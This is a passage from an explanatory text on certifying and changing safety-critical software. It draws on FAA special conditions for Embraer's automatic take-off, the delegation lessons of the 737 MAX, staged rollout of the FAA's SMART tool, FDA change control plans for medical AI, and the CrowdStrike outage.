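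Assurance 2.0 might not have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. It would have required an honest team to list the open hazards as undefeated, and the customer could hardly have overlooked them. But BAE Systems concealed how many there were, and no method of writing arguments prevents that. An examiner therefore has to be able to see the underlying records.

### Approving a function the rules did not foresee

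When a product has a novel or unusual feature that no suitable rule covers, the FAA writes special conditions under section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). These are extra requirements for that product alone, meant to make it as safe as the ordinary rules would.

Embraer's automatic take-off system for the E195-E2, a regional jet, is a recent example. Normally a pilot raises the nose at a speed calculated beforehand. With the new system, pilots set take-off thrust and keep the aircraft on the centreline, while software raises the nose and controls the first part of the climb. Embraer expects the system to shorten take-offs, which would let airlines carry more passengers or fuel from short runways.

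The existing rules allow for differences in how pilots raise the nose, but software varies for other reasons, such as sensor errors. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, describes the special conditions that the FAA proposed on 27 October 2026:

- After an engine failure, the take-off distance may not exceed the one published in the flight manual, even with the expected variations in the system.
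- With both engines running, those variations may lengthen the take-off by at most 1 percent, or 15 metres on a take-off of 1,500 metres.
- Embraer must show that the system does not make the aircraft unsafe to fly, including when it is out of trim.

The public had 30 days to comment. Even if the conditions became final, Embraer would still have to show that the system met them before it could be approved.

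Brazil's authority, ANAC, moved faster. It issued a special condition on 21 September and has since certified the system, as Charpentreau (2026) reported on 30 November in *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff*. At that point the FAA and EASA had not decided, according to the German report *Embraer E195-E2 erhält Zulassung für automatische Starts*.

Embraer applied to the FAA in December 2021. Under eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, such an application lasts five years, so this one expires in December 2026 unless Embraer has already extended it. An extension gives the application a later date, and the design must then meet any rules that took effect between the old date and the new one.

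Special conditions let a regulator respond to a specific design instead of guessing what companies will invent. The FAA has proposed them for a helicopter with electronic flight controls. Its pilots will no longer feel through the stick that they are reaching the limit of their control, so the conditions would require another way to inform them (AVweb's *FAA Proposes Special Conditions For Skyryse Fly-By-Wire R66*).

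The weakness is that the regulator has to know that something is new. Embraer advertised its system as a world first, but Boeing and one of its own delegates agreed not to emphasise MCAS as a new function. As a result, the 737 MAX's most dangerous new feature received much less attention than it should have.

### What the manufacturer's own staff should decide

Once the requirements are fixed, one of the manufacturer's own engineers, acting under authority delegated by the regulator, often decides whether the design meets them. How much this conflict of interest matters depends on what the engineer is deciding.

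To confirm that a warning appears within one second, the delegate checks a test report, and a sceptical FAA engineer can repeat the test. But there may be no agreed test for whether pilots will recognise a failure within four seconds, in which case the FAA depends on the delegate's judgement. If a negative answer would cost the delegate's employer a million dollars per aircraft, the employer has a strong reason to influence that judgement.

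An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the certification of the 737 MAX in 2019. It found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates, and concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. This lack of knowledge is a more serious objection to delegation than the conflict of interest, because an agency that delegates most of the work may lose the knowledge it needs to supervise that work.

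Since December 2020, US law has prohibited the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features of airliners until the FAA itself has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. This limit seems right, because ending delegation altogether would probably create long queues, as in cryptographic module validation, where products have waited most of a year for a government reviewer.

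### Releasing in stages

Approved software can be released in stages. A hospital can start with one ward, an airline with five aircraft, and a driverless taxi company with dry streets in daylight. If a small release goes well, its record helps justify a larger one, within the statistical limits described earlier.

The team should set the criteria for the next stage before the first stage starts, because people who have already announced a date will find reasons to call an ambiguous result a success. The plan needs a measure that would justify widening the release, an event that stops it, and a named person who can stop it without asking the sales department. It must also ensure that staff can still work without the system and that engineers can restore the previous version.

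It is easy to set a trial's target in total inspections, when only inspections of worn parts test whether the software misses wear. Suppose an airline tries software that predicts brake wear while mechanics still measure every brake. The airline plans to expand the software's use after 500 inspections in which it never passes a worn brake. If one brake in 20 is worn, those inspections include about 25 worn brakes. By the zero-failure rule, missing none of them shows only that the software misses fewer than about 12 percent of worn brakes. To show that it misses fewer than 1 percent, the airline would need about 300 worn brakes with no misses, which would take about 6,000 inspections.

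In September 2026 the FAA started using SMART, an AI-driven tool for managing air traffic, at three airports in the Washington area. The agency plans to put it in control towers and airline operations centres across the country. On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office to review the tool and the deployment plan. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*, reports that the lawmakers worry it could interfere with the decisions of experienced controllers or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

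Starting at three airports limits the harm from an early mistake, but success there is weak evidence that the tool will work in the rest of the country. The three airports share a region, much of their weather and some of the most restricted airspace in the United States, so a tool that works there may still fail in other conditions, such as a Denver snowstorm.

The case for an outside audit holds whether or not SMART hallucinates, because the FAA both runs American air traffic control and regulates it. A separate office does the regulating, but the applicant and the authority still belong to the same agency. Auditors could ask which hazards the FAA identified, what it measured before the first controller used the tool, and which results would make it stop the expansion. The lawmakers' concern is largely about publicity if the FAA had put those answers in writing before September, but if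 it had not, the use at three airports is a demonstration rather than a step in a staged release.

After release, the operator must keep monitoring for problems. US manufacturers must report certain serious failures to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, which makes a correction mandatory.

A learned component needs additional monitoring because its performance can decline without an obvious failure. Operators can track how often inputs fall outside the operational design domain, how often users override the output, and how often the output later proves wrong. A drop in overrides may mean either that the model has improved or that users have stopped checking its output.

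### Changing an approved product

US law divides changes to an aircraft's design into minor ones, which have no appreciable effect on its airworthiness, and major ones. For a major change, the applicant must show that the change "and areas affected by the change" comply with the rules. Those areas can be much larger than the change. If an assumption behind the original certification no longer holds, the change automatically counts as significant under the eCFR, and the newest rules generally apply to it.

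Engineers use impact analysis to find what a change affects. Suppose pilots complain that the "no automatic brakes" warning flickers, because the brake controller ignores sensor glitches only if they last less than 10 milliseconds. A programmer raises the limit to 50 milliseconds. The team follows the traces from that line of code to the filter's requirement and tests, updates them, and reruns the tests.

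But the controller also uses the same filtered reading to detect that a thrust lever has moved to the take-off setting, when it must keep the automatic brakes off. It now detects this 40 milliseconds later and could keep braking in the meantime. The team therefore has to repeat the tests of that requirement, check the timing, rerun any proofs that depend on the old value, and ask the safety engineers whether the delay matters. If the team had repeated only the tests of the warning light, whose flickering prompted the original complaint, it would have missed the effect on the brakes.

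The analysis also has to cover effects outside the software. A new version may invalidate a pilot's training, a simulator or the evidence for a back-up system, and an existing security certificate may cover only the old version.

DO-178C lets a team verify a changed data file separately from the program if two main conditions hold. The team must have shown that the program correctly handles every file that fits the declared format and limits, and must be able to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.

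The helicopter weight estimator, which keeps its parameters in a separate file, comes close to meeting the first condition, because no parameters within the limits can cause an overflow. The second condition is much harder for a neural network to meet, because its parameters determine nearly everything it does. Engineers therefore have to retest the model's accuracy from the beginning after retraining.

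### Change plans approved in advance

Makers of medical AI often want to retrain a model several times a year, and a full application for each version would take too long. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The maker can then release changes that follow the plan without a new application. Other changes still need one if they normally would.

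A plan for software that detects pneumonia might allow retraining on images from new scanners. It might require the new version to detect at least as many cases as the old one on a fixed test set, with results reported separately for each hospital. It would not allow the maker to add tuberculosis detection or offer the software for use in children.

If such a plan allows each version to be 1 percentage point worse than the one before, a model that detected 90 percent of cases could be down to 85 percent after five updates without ever breaking the rule. The maker should therefore also compare each version with the one the FDA originally examined. Developers who try version after version on the same test set will eventually pick one that does well on those patients by luck, so they need fresh test data, ideally from somebody who does not build the model.

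Under the plan, the regulator judges the method of checking changes rather than each change. This works well for repeated, similar changes whose effects the maker can measure, but badly for changes whose dangers nobody has thought of yet. Aviation has no real equivalent of such a plan for learned components.

### CrowdStrike and hurried patches

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' computers a small data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines crashed again every time they restarted, so people had to repair them one by one.

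CrowdStrike's program used the file to recognise a new kind of attack. According to the company's analysis, one part of the program was written to compare 21 values with the file, but another part supplied only 20. The mistake had done no harm for months because earlier files never used the 21st value. The new file did use it, so the program read past the end of its list. An automatic checker had approved the file because the checker was also written for 21 values.

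CrowdStrike had not shown that its program could handle every file in the declared format, which is the condition DO-178C sets for treating data separately. It also released data less carefully than code. Customers could run an older version of the program, but data files went to everyone at once. If the company had first sent the file to one machine in a thousand and waited an hour, about 8,500 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

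A security company has a reason to release quickly, because attackers can strike while a release is being staged. Still, an hour's delay would have reduced protection only a little, and a fault that crashes every machine shows up within minutes. Staging is much less useful against slow faults. A trial of a few days would not have revealed the counter on the Boeing 787 that overflowed after 248 days.

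AI has increased the pressure to patch quickly, because it finds flaws faster than people did. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the FAA caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

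One outage attributed to hurried patching does not show that it caused the others, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. But operators of critical systems now have to expect more urgent patches, each with some chance of causing an outage. They can prepare by keeping a realistic test system ready, automating the tests they repeat most often, and practising how to restore the previous version. Impact analysis also has to be quick, because people will skip it if it takes three weeks and attackers need only three days.
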